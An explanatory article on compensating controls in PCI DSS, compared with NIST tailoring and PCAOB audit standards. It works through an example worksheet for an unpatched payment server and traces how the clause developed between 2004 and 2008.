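# Compensating controls: how PCI DSS and other security rules let an organization substitute one safeguard for another

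## What a compensating control is and who decides whether it is good enough

A compensating control is an alternative safeguard that an organization uses when it cannot meet a security requirement as written. The term is common in computer security and financial auditing. Some of the most detailed rules on compensating controls are in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers businesses that store, process or transmit payment card data.

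Suppose a shop runs its card payments through an old server with a flaw that an attacker could exploit over the network. PCI DSS requires the shop to install the patch that fixes the flaw, but the till software crashes on the patched system, and a replacement is months away. The shop instead moves the server to its own segment of the network, blocks every connection except those it needs to take payments, and monitors all traffic to the server. The flaw remains, but an attacker would first have to break into one of the few machines allowed to connect, and the shop has a fair chance of noticing the attempt. If these measures protect card data about as well as the patch would have, the shop may report the patching requirement as met.

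There is a very similar example in an appendix to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1. A company there cannot close a hole because the vendor has not yet released an update, and it combines network segmentation, a short list of devices that may connect, and intrusion monitoring. Under the rules in that appendix, the company needs "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints" that stop it from meeting the requirement. It also has to pass an equivalence test: the substitute must give a "similar level of defense". (The full list runs to six criteria, and the company fills in a worksheet for each requirement it meets this way.)

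"Similar" is a judgement that depends on details nobody can settle in advance, such as whether the firewall blocks everything else and whether anyone reads the alerts on a Sunday. The Council warns that a given compensating control will not work in every environment, so somebody has to look at this particular shop and decide.

### How the card industry enforces its standard

PCI DSS is a private standard written by the PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body. The Council also trains the people who check compliance but leaves enforcement to the card brands, as it explained in *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC on the compliance validation* (2013). The Council's six member brands are American Express, Discover, JCB International, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. Each has its own compliance program, according to the Council's *Where do I direct questions about complying with PCI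 standards?*, and can set its own rules on who must prove compliance and by when.

A shop mostly deals with its acquirer, the bank that processes its card payments and enforces the standard on it. How much proof the shop must provide depends largely on its size. Smaller merchants can report on their own compliance in a self-assessment questionnaire. Larger ones need a full assessment, which ends in a much more detailed document called a Report on Compliance. The cutoff between the two is not exact. Data Protection Report's *FTC orders PCI DSS compliance reports* (2016) puts it at one million card transactions a year. However, the card brands sort merchants into levels, with Level 1 for the largest, and TechTarget's *Report on Compliance (ROC)* lists the questionnaire as open to all merchants at Levels 3 and 4 and to some at Level 2.

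A full assessment is done by an assessor, usually a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) from an outside firm but sometimes a trained employee of the merchant. The assessor first confirms which systems the assessment covers, then tests them against the requirements by examining records and settings, watching systems and staff at work, and interviewing people. For the isolated server, that might mean reading the firewall rules, trying a connection that should fail, and asking who gets the alert.

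The assessor decides whether a compensating control is good enough. Businesses have asked the PCI Security Standards Council to approve their substitutes directly, but it declines because its staff are not on site and cannot see the whole security environment (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012). That seems largely right, since a server's safety depends on everything around it. The assessor has to repeat the judgement at every annual assessment.

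A merchant that fills in the self-assessment questionnaire can also claim a compensating control. Unless it chooses to bring in an assessor, it in effect decides for itself whether the control is good enough.

The finished report goes to whoever asked for it, which for a merchant means the acquirer or the card brand. The merchant has to include the write-up of each compensating control, so the acquirer can object, though it reads only a description of the server that the assessor examined directly. Assessors do not send their reports to the Council, as it confirmed in *Do QSAs and ASVs need to send reports of compliance (ROCs)* (2012), so the body that wrote the equivalence test does not routinely see how assessors apply it.

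The outside assessor works for the merchant. Data Protection Report describes assessor firms as bidding for assessments and calls the companies they assess their clients, which implies that the merchant pays. The shop has therefore hired the firm whose assessor judges its server, and that firm presumably wants to be hired again next year.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, looked into this relationship in March 2016. It ordered nine assessor firms, including Mandiant, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Verizon Enterprise Solutions, to describe how they work and hand over sample assessments (FTC, 2016). It asked what percentage of assessed companies each firm found compliant and how much revenue the firm earned from assessments, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC announces study of PCI DSS assessment companies* (2016). Ropes & Gray's *FTC launches study of assessment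 process for Payment Card Industry Data Security* (2016) lists other questions about conflicts of interest, whether clients have a say in drafting the reports, and how far assessors communicate with the client when they decide whether compensating controls are adequate.

The FTC's orders asked questions and accused nobody. An assessor can hardly judge an isolated server without talking to the people who isolated it. Still, the FTC's choice to name compensating controls is significant. For most requirements, the assessor compares what the merchant did with what the standard prescribes, but the standard prescribes no answer for a compensating control, which gives a hired assessor more room to be generous.

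### What a compensating control is not

Organizations have other ways of dealing with a requirement they cannot meet, and it is easy to mistake them for compensating controls.

A waiver is permission to skip a requirement. If the acquirer waived the patch, the shop would not have to do anything in its place. But when an assessor accepts a compensating control, the requirement still applies, and the shop meets it by other means. Only the brands and acquirers can excuse a business altogether, because they decide whether it has to comply or prove that it complies.

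Risk acceptance is a decision to live with a known gap. The shop's owner might reason that nobody will bother to attack such a small business, write that reasoning down and sign it. Even if the owner is right, the signed document doesn't make an attack any harder, so the assessor has no safeguard to compare with the patch, and the requirement remains unmet.

The shop has ordered a new payment system to fix the gap, but under PCI DSS a control that a business has only scheduled does not count as in place. The assessor has to come back and check it once the work is complete. The isolation and monitoring can count today because they are already running. A sensible shop will have both these substitute controls and a plan to fix the gap.

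Taking a system out of scope is the easiest of these to confuse with a compensating control, because the same firewall can serve either purpose. PCI DSS covers the systems that handle card data, the systems with unrestricted connections to them, and anything else that could affect the security of that data. On a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, that includes all of the shop's systems. If the shop uses segmentation to isolate its payment systems so well that a hacked office computer could not endanger card data, the office computer is out of scope and the requirements no longer apply to it.

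Isolating the payment server may take the office computers out of scope, but the server itself stays in scope because it processes card data. The shop still has to show that isolation and monitoring make up for the missing patch. The assessor has to check the isolation for both purposes. To decide scope, the assessor asks whether a compromised office computer could harm card data. To judge the compensating control, the assessor asks whether an attacker could still reach the flaw in the server, and whether the shop would notice.

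### Two other definitions, and a firm too small to separate duties

Outside the card industry the same term carries different conditions, and different people apply them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, writes security guidance for federal computer systems. It publishes baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Federal agencies have to start from a baseline, and other organizations may. They then adjust the baseline to their own circumstances. NIST calls this tailoring, and it includes choosing compensating controls.

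NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* gives three common reasons for using a substitute: the baseline control is technically infeasible, it is not cost-effective, or it would interfere with the organization's mission. The substitute must provide "equivalent or comparable protection". The organization looks for one in NIST's catalog of controls and goes elsewhere only if the catalog has nothing suitable. It records why it could not implement the original control and how the substitute satisfies the requirement.

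On paper that is about as strict as the card industry's test, but under NIST's guidance the organization assesses and accepts the remaining risk itself, and its own responsible officials approve the security plan that contains the reasoning. Risk acceptance, which cannot satisfy a PCI DSS requirement, is therefore a normal last step under NIST's guidance once the substitute is in place. Organizations may not tailor out controls that federal law or policy requires, and NIST warns in a footnote that compensating controls are not a way to avoid requirements. However, NIST relies on people inside the organization to follow that footnote.

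Financial auditors use the term in yet another sense. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US public companies, and under its standard *AS 2201* the auditor gives an opinion on a company's internal controls over financial reporting. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are gaps that leave a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors) will get into the accounts and not be caught in time. If a company has even one material weakness, its controls are not effective.

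The severity of a gap depends on how likely it is to let an error through and how large that error could be, not on whether an error has happened. The auditor considers compensating controls when judging severity, but under the PCAOB's standard a control counts only if it works precisely enough to prevent or catch a material error. The company does not have to show a constraint. The deficiency remains, and the auditor still reports it to management in writing, but with a lower grade of severity. By contrast, a PCI DSS assessor who accepts a compensating control treats the requirement as in place.

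The case of a small firm shows how much these rules differ. Separation of duties means dividing jobs so that no single employee can both take something and hide the loss. For example, whoever looks after the stock should not also keep the stock records. A firm with only a few employees may not have enough people to do this.

*Staff Views* (2009), the PCAOB staff's guidance for auditors of smaller companies, describes an office furnishings supplier that keeps certain key components in a locked storeroom. The storeroom keeper looks after these parts and can also get into the accounting records that track them. To make up for this, the purchasing manager occasionally spot-checks the components and reconciles the results with the inventory ledger and the general ledger. The firm also includes the components in its year-end count, and computer access controls stop the storeroom keeper from entering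 transactions or changing the related balances in the general ledger.

The auditor tests these controls. In the staff's example, the auditor watches the year-end count, inspects the paperwork for some of the spot-checks, follows up any discrepancies, and evaluates the access controls to find out whether a serious loss of components would come to light. Suppose that a loss of $100,000 would be material for this firm. A "management review" helps only if it is precise enough to detect a loss of that size. A manager who glances at the monthly stock total could easily miss the loss if the total moves by more than that in an ordinary month, while a manager who counts the components and compares them with the ledger would probably find it.

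If the firm keeps its stock records on a low-impact computer system under NIST's baselines, it has nothing to compensate for, because separation of duties appears only in the moderate and high baselines. At those levels, NIST offers small organizations several possible substitutes: more frequent auditing, role-specific training, or stronger personnel screening. The firm could screen its storeroom keeper more thoroughly, write down its reasons and have its own official approve the plan. That might be sensible, but it would do very little for the financial auditor, because a background check makes theft less likely without detecting a wrong inventory figure.

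If PCI DSS required the firm to keep the two jobs apart, the purchasing manager's spot-checks might still be acceptable, but the firm would have more to prove. It would have to document that it lacks the staff to separate the jobs, and offer something beyond what the standard already requires. Unless it is small enough to use the questionnaire, it would also have to convince an assessor, and do so again the following year.

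## The payment-card rule today: six criteria, a worksheet and a yearly check

The six criteria for compensating controls are in Appendix B of PCI DSS version 4.0.1, and the Compensating Controls Worksheet is in Appendix C. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) published this version in June 2024 and retired version 4.0 at the end of that year. The Council may revise the standard again. Its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited comments until 20 July 2026 on whether version 4.0.1 needs changing, and described it as the currently published version.

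On 10 June 2026, PCI SSC announced guidance on compensating controls and on the customized approach, a separate option for organizations that could meet a requirement but prefer to achieve its goal with a control they design themselves. The guidance includes completed sample worksheets, according to the announcement. It adds no new requirements, as the consulting firm Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026) points out, so compensating controls are still judged against Appendix B.

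### What counts as a constraint

Appendix B does not define a "legitimate" constraint. Lauren Holloway, the Council's director of data security standards, said on the PCI SSC blog that a common case is an old system or process that the organization cannot update. The shop's payment server fits that description.

What doesn't count is clearer. O'Connor and Bloomfield, two of the Council's staff, rule out poor planning and "business convenience to please the customers" in *All About INFI*. The security company Tripwire adds that an organization can't cite a qualified employee's vacation as a reason.

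These exclusions leave some cases open to dispute. Many retailers stop changing their systems during the holiday season, so critical patches wait until January. SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* (2021), written by a working assessor, uses such a freeze to show how extra logging, tighter access and intrusion protection can compensate for late patches. A stricter assessor could reply that the holidays come every year and the retailer should have planned for them. The retailer would have a better case if it could document what a failed patch would do to its tills in December, and why it could not test the patch elsewhere first.

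Whether cost can justify a substitute is also a matter of judgement. Appendix B accepts "business" constraints without mentioning money, whereas NIST's guidance for federal agencies lists poor cost-effectiveness as a reason for using a substitute. SecureTrust's assessor thought one client had a valid reason because meeting the requirement would have cost $2 million and the client did not have the budget. He saw simple non-compliance in another client, who got behind and forgot to rerun a scan after fixing some vulnerabilities. A company that avoids the $2 million still has to build something that protects card data about as well, and Tripwire warns that the supporting risk analysis alone sometimes costs more than fixing the original problem.

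A constraint does not have to be temporary, and Appendix B does not limit how many years a company can use a compensating control. SecureTrust describes a stricter school of thought, in which a company uses the control in the first year, budgets for the proper fix in the second and installs it in the third. The SecureTrust assessor accepts the same control year after year if the company still needs it and it still works. However, a budget shortage that recurs every year starts to look like poor planning.

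### The six criteria

The substitute must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement. To find the intent, the organization looks up the objective printed with most requirements, or the note on the requirement's purpose if there is no objective. A safeguard that serves a different goal does not qualify. Backups, for example, could not replace patching on the shop's server, because they help the shop recover from an attack, while the patching requirement exists to prevent one. Appendix B does not define "rigor", but it most naturally means that the substitute must be as strict and dependable as the original, so a promise to look at the server's traffic whenever staff have time would not be enough.

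A compensating control must also provide a "similar level of defense", which rules out substitutes that have the right aim but are too weak. ZenGRC, which makes compliance software, illustrates this with a cabin that has an empty doorway and a bear outside. A curtain won't keep the bear out. A dresser might, but ZenGRC says the control fails if the bear is more likely to get past the dresser than past a door. That is stricter than "similar", which seems to allow slightly less protection. Nobody can measure the difference precisely for a computer network, so much depends on how strict the assessor is.

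The substitute has to go "above and beyond" the other PCI DSS requirements, so an organization can't compensate for breaking one requirement just by meeting the others. Appendix B gives three rules for judging whether a substitute does this. It numbers them together as a separate criterion, although they only explain the "above and beyond" criterion.

Under one rule, an organization cannot count a safeguard as a compensating control if PCI DSS already requires it for the item under review. The standard's example is an administrator password sent over the network in cleartext, which anyone who intercepts it can read. PCI DSS requires encryption here. Complex passwords and account lockouts after repeated wrong guesses cannot replace it, because an eavesdropper doesn't need to guess. PCI DSS also already requires both measures for passwords, so neither is an extra safeguard.

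An organization may count a control as a compensating control if PCI DSS requires it only in some other area. The appendix gives no example, but some requirements apply only to service providers, the companies that handle or secure card data for other businesses. A merchant that voluntarily adopted one of these controls could presumably count it, provided it addressed the same risk as the requirement the merchant could not meet.

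The remaining rule allows an organization to combine existing requirements with new controls. The standard illustrates it with the example, described earlier, of a vulnerability with no vendor patch. Every organization under PCI DSS must already control network traffic and monitor its systems, so an ordinary firewall and ordinary log reviews would not be enough. The combination in the example adds protection that the standard did not already require of the company.

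The substitute must address the additional risk of not following the requirement. This overlaps with the "similar level of defense" test, but it helps catch side effects. For example, a server that cannot take one patch may not be able to take the next, and a control designed only for the first flaw will not protect against the second.

Finally, the substitute must address the requirement "currently and in the future". It can't make up for a task that the organization has already missed. The Council added this wording in version 4.0, but Holloway called it a clarification and said the Council had never intended compensating controls to work retroactively.

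### Whether any requirement allows no substitute

The ban on keeping card security codes is the rule most likely to allow no compensating control. PCI DSS Requirement 3.3.1 forbids merchants to store these codes after the bank has authorized a payment, even if encrypted. Tripwire says compensating controls are generally available, with the storage of such data as the only exception. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* notes that the customized approach doesn't cover this requirement either.

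But the Council does allow compensating controls for at least one form of this storage. Call centers often record calls in which customers read their security codes aloud. PCI SSC's *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?* calls it a violation to keep such a recording after authorization. The company has to make every effort to keep the code out of the recording, using muting or redaction technology where available. If that is impossible, the company should securely delete the code as soon as the payment goes through. It should use compensating controls only if a legitimate constraint also rules out deletion.

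At a minimum, the company must then assess the risk every year and after any significant change, protect the codes under the other applicable requirements, stop people from reaching them or searching the recordings for them, and document all of this with a detailed justification. The assessor checks these controls annually.

These measures seem unlikely to give a similar level of defense, because a thief might get a code out of a locked archive but cannot steal one that the company has deleted. The Council describes the controls as mitigating the risk of storage, which is a more modest aim. Even so, it has not made the ban absolute, and Appendix B does not list any requirements for which compensating controls are forbidden. The appendix also explains how to find the intent of a requirement that is not eligible for the customized approach, which would be pointless if compensating controls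 were unavailable for that requirement too.

### The shop's worksheet

SecureTrust says an organization must complete a separate worksheet for each requirement, even if the same controls cover several. The main requirement for the shop's payment server is 6.3.3, which gives organizations one month from a patch's release to fix a critical vulnerability, according to PCI SSC's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities*.

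The worksheet below follows the six boxes in Appendix C, and all its dates and figures are invented. The vendor released the patch on 2 March, so the deadline was 2 April. The assessor visited on 14 September.

| Box | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The till software crashed in all three trials on a patched copy of the server. Its maker has confirmed in writing that it will not fix this version. The shop cannot switch off the flawed service because the tills use it. A replacement system arrives in November. |
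| Definition of compensating controls | Since 16 March the server has been on its own network segment. A firewall allows connections from six tills and one maintenance computer, plus the link to the payment processor, and blocks everything else, including 60 office computers. An intrusion prevention system inspects all traffic to the server, blocks the known attack and alerts a monitoring firm that responds within 15 minutes at any hour. |
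| Objective | Original control: stop attackers from using a known flaw to take over the server. Compensating control: stop attackers from reaching the flaw, and block and report any attempt from a machine that can connect. |
| Identified risk | The flaw remains. An attacker who took over a till or the maintenance computer could reach it, perhaps with a new version of the attack that the intrusion prevention system does not recognize. |
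| Validation | The assessor read the firewall rules and tried to connect from ten office computers, without success. A harmless imitation of the attack, sent from a till, did not get through, and the monitoring firm received an alert four minutes later. Firewall and alert logs run from 16 March to the day of the visit. |
| Maintenance | The network manager approves every change to the firewall rules. The shop repeats the connection test monthly, and the monitoring firm updates the list of known attacks daily. The shop will retire the server in November. |

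An assessor might well accept this. The weakest point is that an attack could still come from one of the seven machines that can connect, and a patch would have stopped that attack too. If those machines are also used for email or web browsing, the assessor should probably ask for more.

The shop is likely to need a second worksheet. PCI DSS requires internal vulnerability scans, and Requirement 11.3.1 obliges the shop to resolve any critical or high-risk vulnerability they find. The Council distinguishes resolving a vulnerability, which means fixing it, from "addressing" it, which can include using a compensating control. Until November, the scans will keep finding the flaw and the shop can only address it.

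### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the till software runs well on the patched system, and the shop skipped the patch because installing it would have meant closing early on a Saturday and annoying customers. The shop then has no constraint. The firewall may be excellent, but the assessor has no reason to weigh it against the patch, because the shop could have installed the patch.

If the monitoring firm worked only on weekdays from nine to five, and the intrusion system sent alerts without blocking anything, the controls would have the right purpose but too little rigor. A patch works all weekend, but with these controls, no one would respond until Monday morning if an attacker took over a till on Friday night.

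Suppose the shop's manager wants to run sales reports from his desk, and the network manager makes this easy by opening the firewall to all 60 office computers. If one employee then opened a malicious email attachment, an attacker could reach the server. The shop would no longer have a similar level of defense, even though every device named in the worksheet was still there.

A cheaper version of the plan would leave the server where it was and rely on anti-malware software, strong passwords and regular log reviews. It would fail the "above and beyond" test because PCI DSS already requires all of these for this server.

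The shop could fail the added-risk criterion even if its controls stay the same. Suppose that in June the vendor releases a patch for a different critical flaw, and it installs only on top of the March patch. The server now has two unpatched flaws. The worksheet covers only one of them, and nobody has checked whether the intrusion system recognizes attacks on the other. The shop would have to extend its controls and justify them again.

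The easiest mistake is to put the controls in place too late. If the shop had isolated the server on 7 September, a week before the assessor arrived, the server would have gone five months past its deadline with neither the patch nor a substitute. The controls might be good enough from September onward, but they could not cover April to August. SecureTrust's assessor checks for this gap. For a logging control, he wants to see entries from months ago, when the original control stopped being workable, as well as entries from today.

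The shop might also avoid the patching worksheet altogether by giving the flaw a lower risk ranking. PCI DSS lets organizations rank vulnerabilities by the risk in their own environment, without having to accept anyone else's ranking. If the shop could justify ranking the flaw as less than critical because the server is so well isolated, the one-month deadline would not apply, and the shop could set a deadline based on its own view of the risk. If the ranking were also below high-risk, the shop could address the flaw found by its scans without fixing it. The same firewall would then serve much the same purpose without having to meet the six criteria. Because a lower ranking would save the shop so much work, an assessor should examine the justification closely.

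### Missed deadlines and Items Noted for Improvement

Some requirements are tasks that an organization has to repeat on a schedule. For example, an approved outside vendor must scan the organization's internet-facing systems at least once every three months. If the organization misses a scan in May, it can run one in June, but it can't find out what a scan would have shown in May.

The Council has tried several ways of recording such lapses. Version 4.0 originally included a reporting option called "In Place with Remediation", which the Council withdrew in December 2022 after industry feedback (PCI SSC, 2022). The Council replaced it with the Items Noted for Improvement (INFI) worksheet. From 28 June 2023, Qualified Security Assessors had to complete one for every version 4.0 assessment that ended in a Report on Compliance (PCI SSC, 2023). The worksheet was shared only between the assessor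 and the organization.

O'Connor and Bloomfield use a made-up rule that staff must cycle to work to limit air pollution to explain how an item for improvement differs from a compensating control. An employee who rides a quad bike instead breaks the rule. A company that runs a shuttle bus in bad weather has a compensating control, because it knew the weather would sometimes make cycling impractical and arranged an alternative. A punctured tire is an item for improvement. In *PCI DSS v4.0*, Sutcliffe, White and Holloway have the employee use motorized transport for a few days until the puncture is fixed, and the company then gives everyone a repair kit.

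The worksheet lasted less than nine months. The Council discontinued it with immediate effect on 20 March 2024, in PCI SSC's *Items Noted for Improvement (INFI) Worksheet Discontinued* (2024). In an accompanying blog post, the Council said that the form had created business challenges that outweighed its benefits, and that people had misunderstood it and used it in ways the Council did not intend.

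In the same month, the Council answered a question that assessors had been asking for years, according to the security firm TrustedSec's *Lapse of Control*. PCI SSC's *Can a compensating control be used for requirements with a periodic or defined frequency* says that an organization cannot use a compensating control to make up for a deadline it has already missed, such as one for installing a critical patch. The assessor may still mark the requirement as in place if the organization has since done the task properly and meets four conditions. It must have a documented, repeatable process, show that an exceptional circumstance caused the lapse, show that it has dealt with the cause, and have changed its process to prevent a repeat. Poor security practices and recurring failures do not count as exceptional.

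These conditions are close to what the INFI worksheet recorded. Assessors now describe the lapse and its correction in their working papers and in the Report on Compliance. In principle, this gives an acquirer more to read than the worksheet did, since only the assessor and the client shared that form.

The shop could not use this route if it had isolated its server only in September, because the route covers a required step taken late, and the shop still would not have installed the patch. A compensating control is a different safeguard put in place on time, so an organization that knows in advance that it will miss a scan can still use one. Sutcliffe and colleagues describe an organization that cannot run a quarterly scan because of a technical constraint. It uses alternative controls to cover the short-term risk, then returns to its schedule once it has solved the problem.

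TrustedSec welcomed the Council's answer but noted that it leaves assessors to decide when a lapse is exceptional and when it is an egregious failure. That is probably unavoidable. A single scan missed after a fire at the data center is easy to excuse, and skipping scans all year until just before the assessor's visit is not, but many lapses will fall in between.

### What the assessor has to do

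The yearly reassessment covers all six criteria, even if the control was approved last year. O'Reilly's *The Art of Compensating Control*, a chapter in a practitioners' handbook, warns that assessors can differ greatly in how they weigh these risks and that a control accepted today may not be acceptable a year later.

A chart by O'Connor and Bloomfield, based on a questionnaire for assessor firms, suggests where these judgements arise. It counts 123 examples of compensating controls for the requirements on identifying users and controlling logins, 68 for protecting stored card data, 45 for developing and maintaining secure systems (which includes patching), and 29 for security testing. The counts suggest that logins cause more trouble than unpatched servers, but without a total number of assessments, they can't show how often organizations use substitutes.

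A good control can still fail an assessment if its worksheet is poor. In its June 2026 announcement, the Council warned that an assessor may be unable to confirm that a control works if the documentation is incomplete. It also said the documents should make sense without unwritten background. People who have not seen the server will read the worksheet after the assessor does. SecureTrust's assessor advises clients to describe the control as if the reader had never worked in information security. If extra logging is part of the control, the worksheet should explain what the system logs, who monitors the logs and what they do after an incident.

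Under the Council's 2026 guidance, the organization is responsible for developing, implementing and maintaining its compensating control, and an assessor who helped design or implement the control cannot assess it. Version 4.0.1 states this explicitly only for the customized approach, but the Council's announcement applies it equally to compensating controls.

This can be hard to follow in practice. SecureTrust's assessor writes the worksheet with his client, and he says that some assessors write it alone. An assessor can describe a firewall that the shop has already installed without helping to design it. But if he notices while drafting that the office computers can still reach the server, and tells the shop which rule to add, he has arguably helped to design the control, and somebody else should assess it in September.

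That person might work for the same firm. Forvis Mazars advises organizations to confirm that "the individual or team" doing the assessment did not help build the control, which suggests that one firm could do both jobs with different staff. The rule stops assessors from reviewing controls they helped build, but it does little about the firm's interest in being hired again.

Appendix B requires the organization to have processes for keeping the control effective after the assessor leaves. Suppose the shop's firewall breaks in October and a contractor installs a new one with the factory settings. The September report was accurate, but the office computers can now reach the server. The shop will find out within weeks if the network manager runs the monthly connection test, but if he has stopped running it, the assessor may not discover the problem until the following September.

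## Unencrypted card numbers, 2004 to 2008: why the clause was written

The card industry's written rules on compensating controls grew out of a problem with encryption. The card companies issued the first version of PCI DSS in December 2004 and expected businesses to comply by June 2005. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner told Computerworld that many large companies were still struggling to encrypt the card numbers they stored more than a year after that deadline (*Analysts*, 2006).

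### The requirement that older systems could not meet

Under PCI DSS Requirement 3.4, businesses had to make card numbers unreadable wherever they stored them, including on backup tapes and in log files. This protection matters most when other defenses have failed, because an intruder who gets past the firewall and copies an encrypted database can't use the card numbers without the key.

The *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2006), version 1.1, listed four ways to comply. A business could encrypt the card number or truncate it to some of its digits. It could also replace the number with a token, a stand-in value useless to a thief, or with a hash, a scrambled version designed so that nobody can turn it back into the number.

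A shop that only needs to match receipts to sales can keep just the last four digits of the card number. But a business that charges the same card every month needs the full number, so it can't use truncation or hashing. Encryption was the obvious choice for many companies, and people in the industry often talked about Requirement 3.4 as if it allowed only encryption.

Encryption was hard to add to an old system, because every program that used the card number then had to decrypt it. Seana Pitt, an American Express executive who chaired the new PCI Security Standards Council, told eWeek in September 2006 that older retailers had been especially concerned. Encrypting data on a mainframe, she said, was "costly and it takes a long time". Version 1.1 of PCI DSS also required companies to change their encryption keys at least once a year and to divide them so that no employee could reconstruct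 a whole key alone.

Some companies were already using substitutes. Litan told Computerworld that everyone who worked with an assessor knew this was possible, but that the card companies had never acknowledged it in writing. Companies therefore had to guess what to build, and had little to cite if their next assessor disagreed.

### What version 1.1 accepted instead

The card companies released version 1.1 in September 2006, the same week they announced the Council's creation. Appendix B of that version allowed compensating controls for "most PCI DSS requirements", but gave detailed instructions only for Requirement 3.4. A company had to do a risk analysis and have a technical or documented business constraint. The substitute control had to go beyond what the standard already required and meet four conditions.

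If a department store kept two million readable card numbers in a mainframe database, it first had to separate the database further from its other systems, for example by putting it on its own network segment. It also had to be able to restrict access by network address, application, user account and type of data, so that perhaps only the billing program on two named servers could connect.

The store also had to control database logins separately from Active Directory or a similar system, where companies keep their staff accounts. That way, a thief with a stolen staff password would not automatically get into the database. Finally, the store had to prevent or detect common attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to extract the site's data.

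A company could meet the last condition with software that only detected attacks, though monitoring was not a separate condition. Ordinary monitoring did not count as an extra safeguard, because version 1.1 already required every business to run intrusion detection and review its logs daily.

### How people judged the change

Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor who specialized in retail security, told eWeek that the new version was "a bow to reality". He thought the first version had described what people should do, while the revision took account of what they were doing. Other changes fit that description, such as letting businesses check critical system files for unauthorized changes once a week instead of once a day. But the revision was stricter about wireless devices, requiring businesses to search for rogue ones even if they had no wireless network.

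Pitt disagreed that the standard had become weaker. She told Computerworld that a company could leave card numbers unencrypted only if it could demonstrate "other equally good measures". Litan thought companies could relax a bit about encryption without giving it up. Amichai Shulman of the security vendor Imperva said that encrypting individual database fields had caused most of the trouble with the previous version, and that the change made the standard more practical.

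The security practitioner Adam Shostack thought the substitutes left out important risks. In the comments on Shostack + Friends Blog's *New PCI DSS is out*, he pointed out that encryption also protects data when someone steals a computer, resells one without wiping it properly, or loses a backup. None of the four conditions covered these cases. He added that breach-notification laws had shown that all three were reasonably common and were reported more often than SQL injection attacks.

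Shostack seems to have been right about the four conditions. If a courier lost the department store's backup tape, whoever found it could read two million card numbers, however well the store had isolated its mainframe. Version 1.1 required all businesses, including those that encrypted their tapes, to store backups securely and send them by a courier who could track them, so these measures could not make up for leaving a tape readable. A strict assessor could still have asked for more, because a substitute also had to meet a general definition in the standard's glossary, which covered any additional risk. But a company that worked through the four conditions might never have thought about its tapes.

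Another commenter on Shostack's blog, who signed as Duncan, complained that few substitutes had been approved so far. Large merchants and processors needed approval from their auditor or regional card authority, which in his case was Visa. In his view, encryption or masking was still effectively compulsory for the largest companies. He gave no figures, but his account is compatible with Litan's, since assessors may well have discussed substitutes regularly while the card companies, which had promised nothing in writing, rejected many of them.

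Duncan did not want approvals to become too easy, either. He called the new flexibility sensible, but thought it would be a major step backward if companies used it to gut the standard. He also considered employees a bigger threat than hackers, and thought encryption made it hard for employees to mishandle card data.

Others expected the burden of proof to discourage most companies from using the clause. Michele Borovac, marketing director of the storage vendor Decru, told eWeek that certification was much more onerous for compensating controls than for encryption, whether or not the card companies had intended this as a deterrent. David King, chief information officer of the cinema chain Regal Entertainment Group, agreed. He expected a set of substitutes to need constant attention as technology and circumstances changed, and he thought encryption would be much cheaper.

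Regal encrypted each card number when scanning the card, sent it to the payment provider and kept it out of Regal's back-office systems and databases. The company lost some of its ability to study customers' buying patterns, a loss King considered acceptable. That was probably an easier choice for a cinema chain than for a retailer whose mainframe programs had relied on card numbers for years.

### From "similar force" to "similar level of defense"

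The *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard Glossary, Abbreviations and Acronyms*, which accompanied version 1.1, gave the general definition of compensating controls. Its criteria on intent and rigor, going "above and beyond", and additional risk are close to today's. But a substitute also had to "repel a compromise attempt with similar force".

That phrase suits a firewall or a patch, which can stop an attack, but it suits encryption badly. The glossary defined a compromise as an intrusion into a computer system, and encrypting a database only makes the data useless to an intruder who gets in. Read literally, the phrase meant that the department store had to show only that its firewall could repel an intruder as forcefully as encryption could, which is easy because encryption doesn't repel intruders.

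The Council had replaced the phrase by version 1.2, published in October 2008. The new text appears in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2009), version 1.2.1, which made only minor corrections to version 1.2. A substitute now had to provide a "similar level of defense", so that it offset the risk the original requirement was designed to defend against.

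The department store would therefore have to start from the purpose of Requirement 3.4, which is to stop people who obtain card numbers from reading them, so it would have to explain what happens if someone loses a tape. The new wording also works better for requirements that aren't meant to repel attacks, such as giving each employee a separate user name so that the company can trace who did what. But it kept the word "similar", which still leaves room for the assessor's judgment.

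### The general clause of 2008

Appendix B had allowed compensating controls for most requirements since 2006. Version 1.2 made the appendix usable for those requirements, without extending compensating controls to any others. It moved the criteria from the glossary into the appendix, added the three rules for judging whether a control goes "above and beyond", and reduced the long instructions on Requirement 3.4 to an example.

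In that example, a company that could not make its card numbers unreadable might combine internal network segmentation, filtering by network or device address, and two-factor authentication for people already inside the network. Two-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a small device. The example no longer included separate database logins or protection against SQL injection. The latter may have been dropped because, from the end of June 2008, businesses had to protect all their web-facing applications against known attacks anyway. The example still did not address lost tapes. According to a note, the examples were only illustrations, and the assessor had to decide whether a control was sufficient.

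The 2008 text also gave an example, which the current appendix lacks, of the rule on controls that PCI DSS requires only in another area. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication for connections from outside the network. If a company's internal systems could not encrypt administrators' passwords as they crossed the network, it could compensate by requiring two-factor authentication there too. An eavesdropper could still copy the password, but could not log in with it alone.

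The assessor now had to evaluate every compensating control thoroughly at each annual assessment. The 2006 appendix had required only a thorough evaluation after the company implemented the control.

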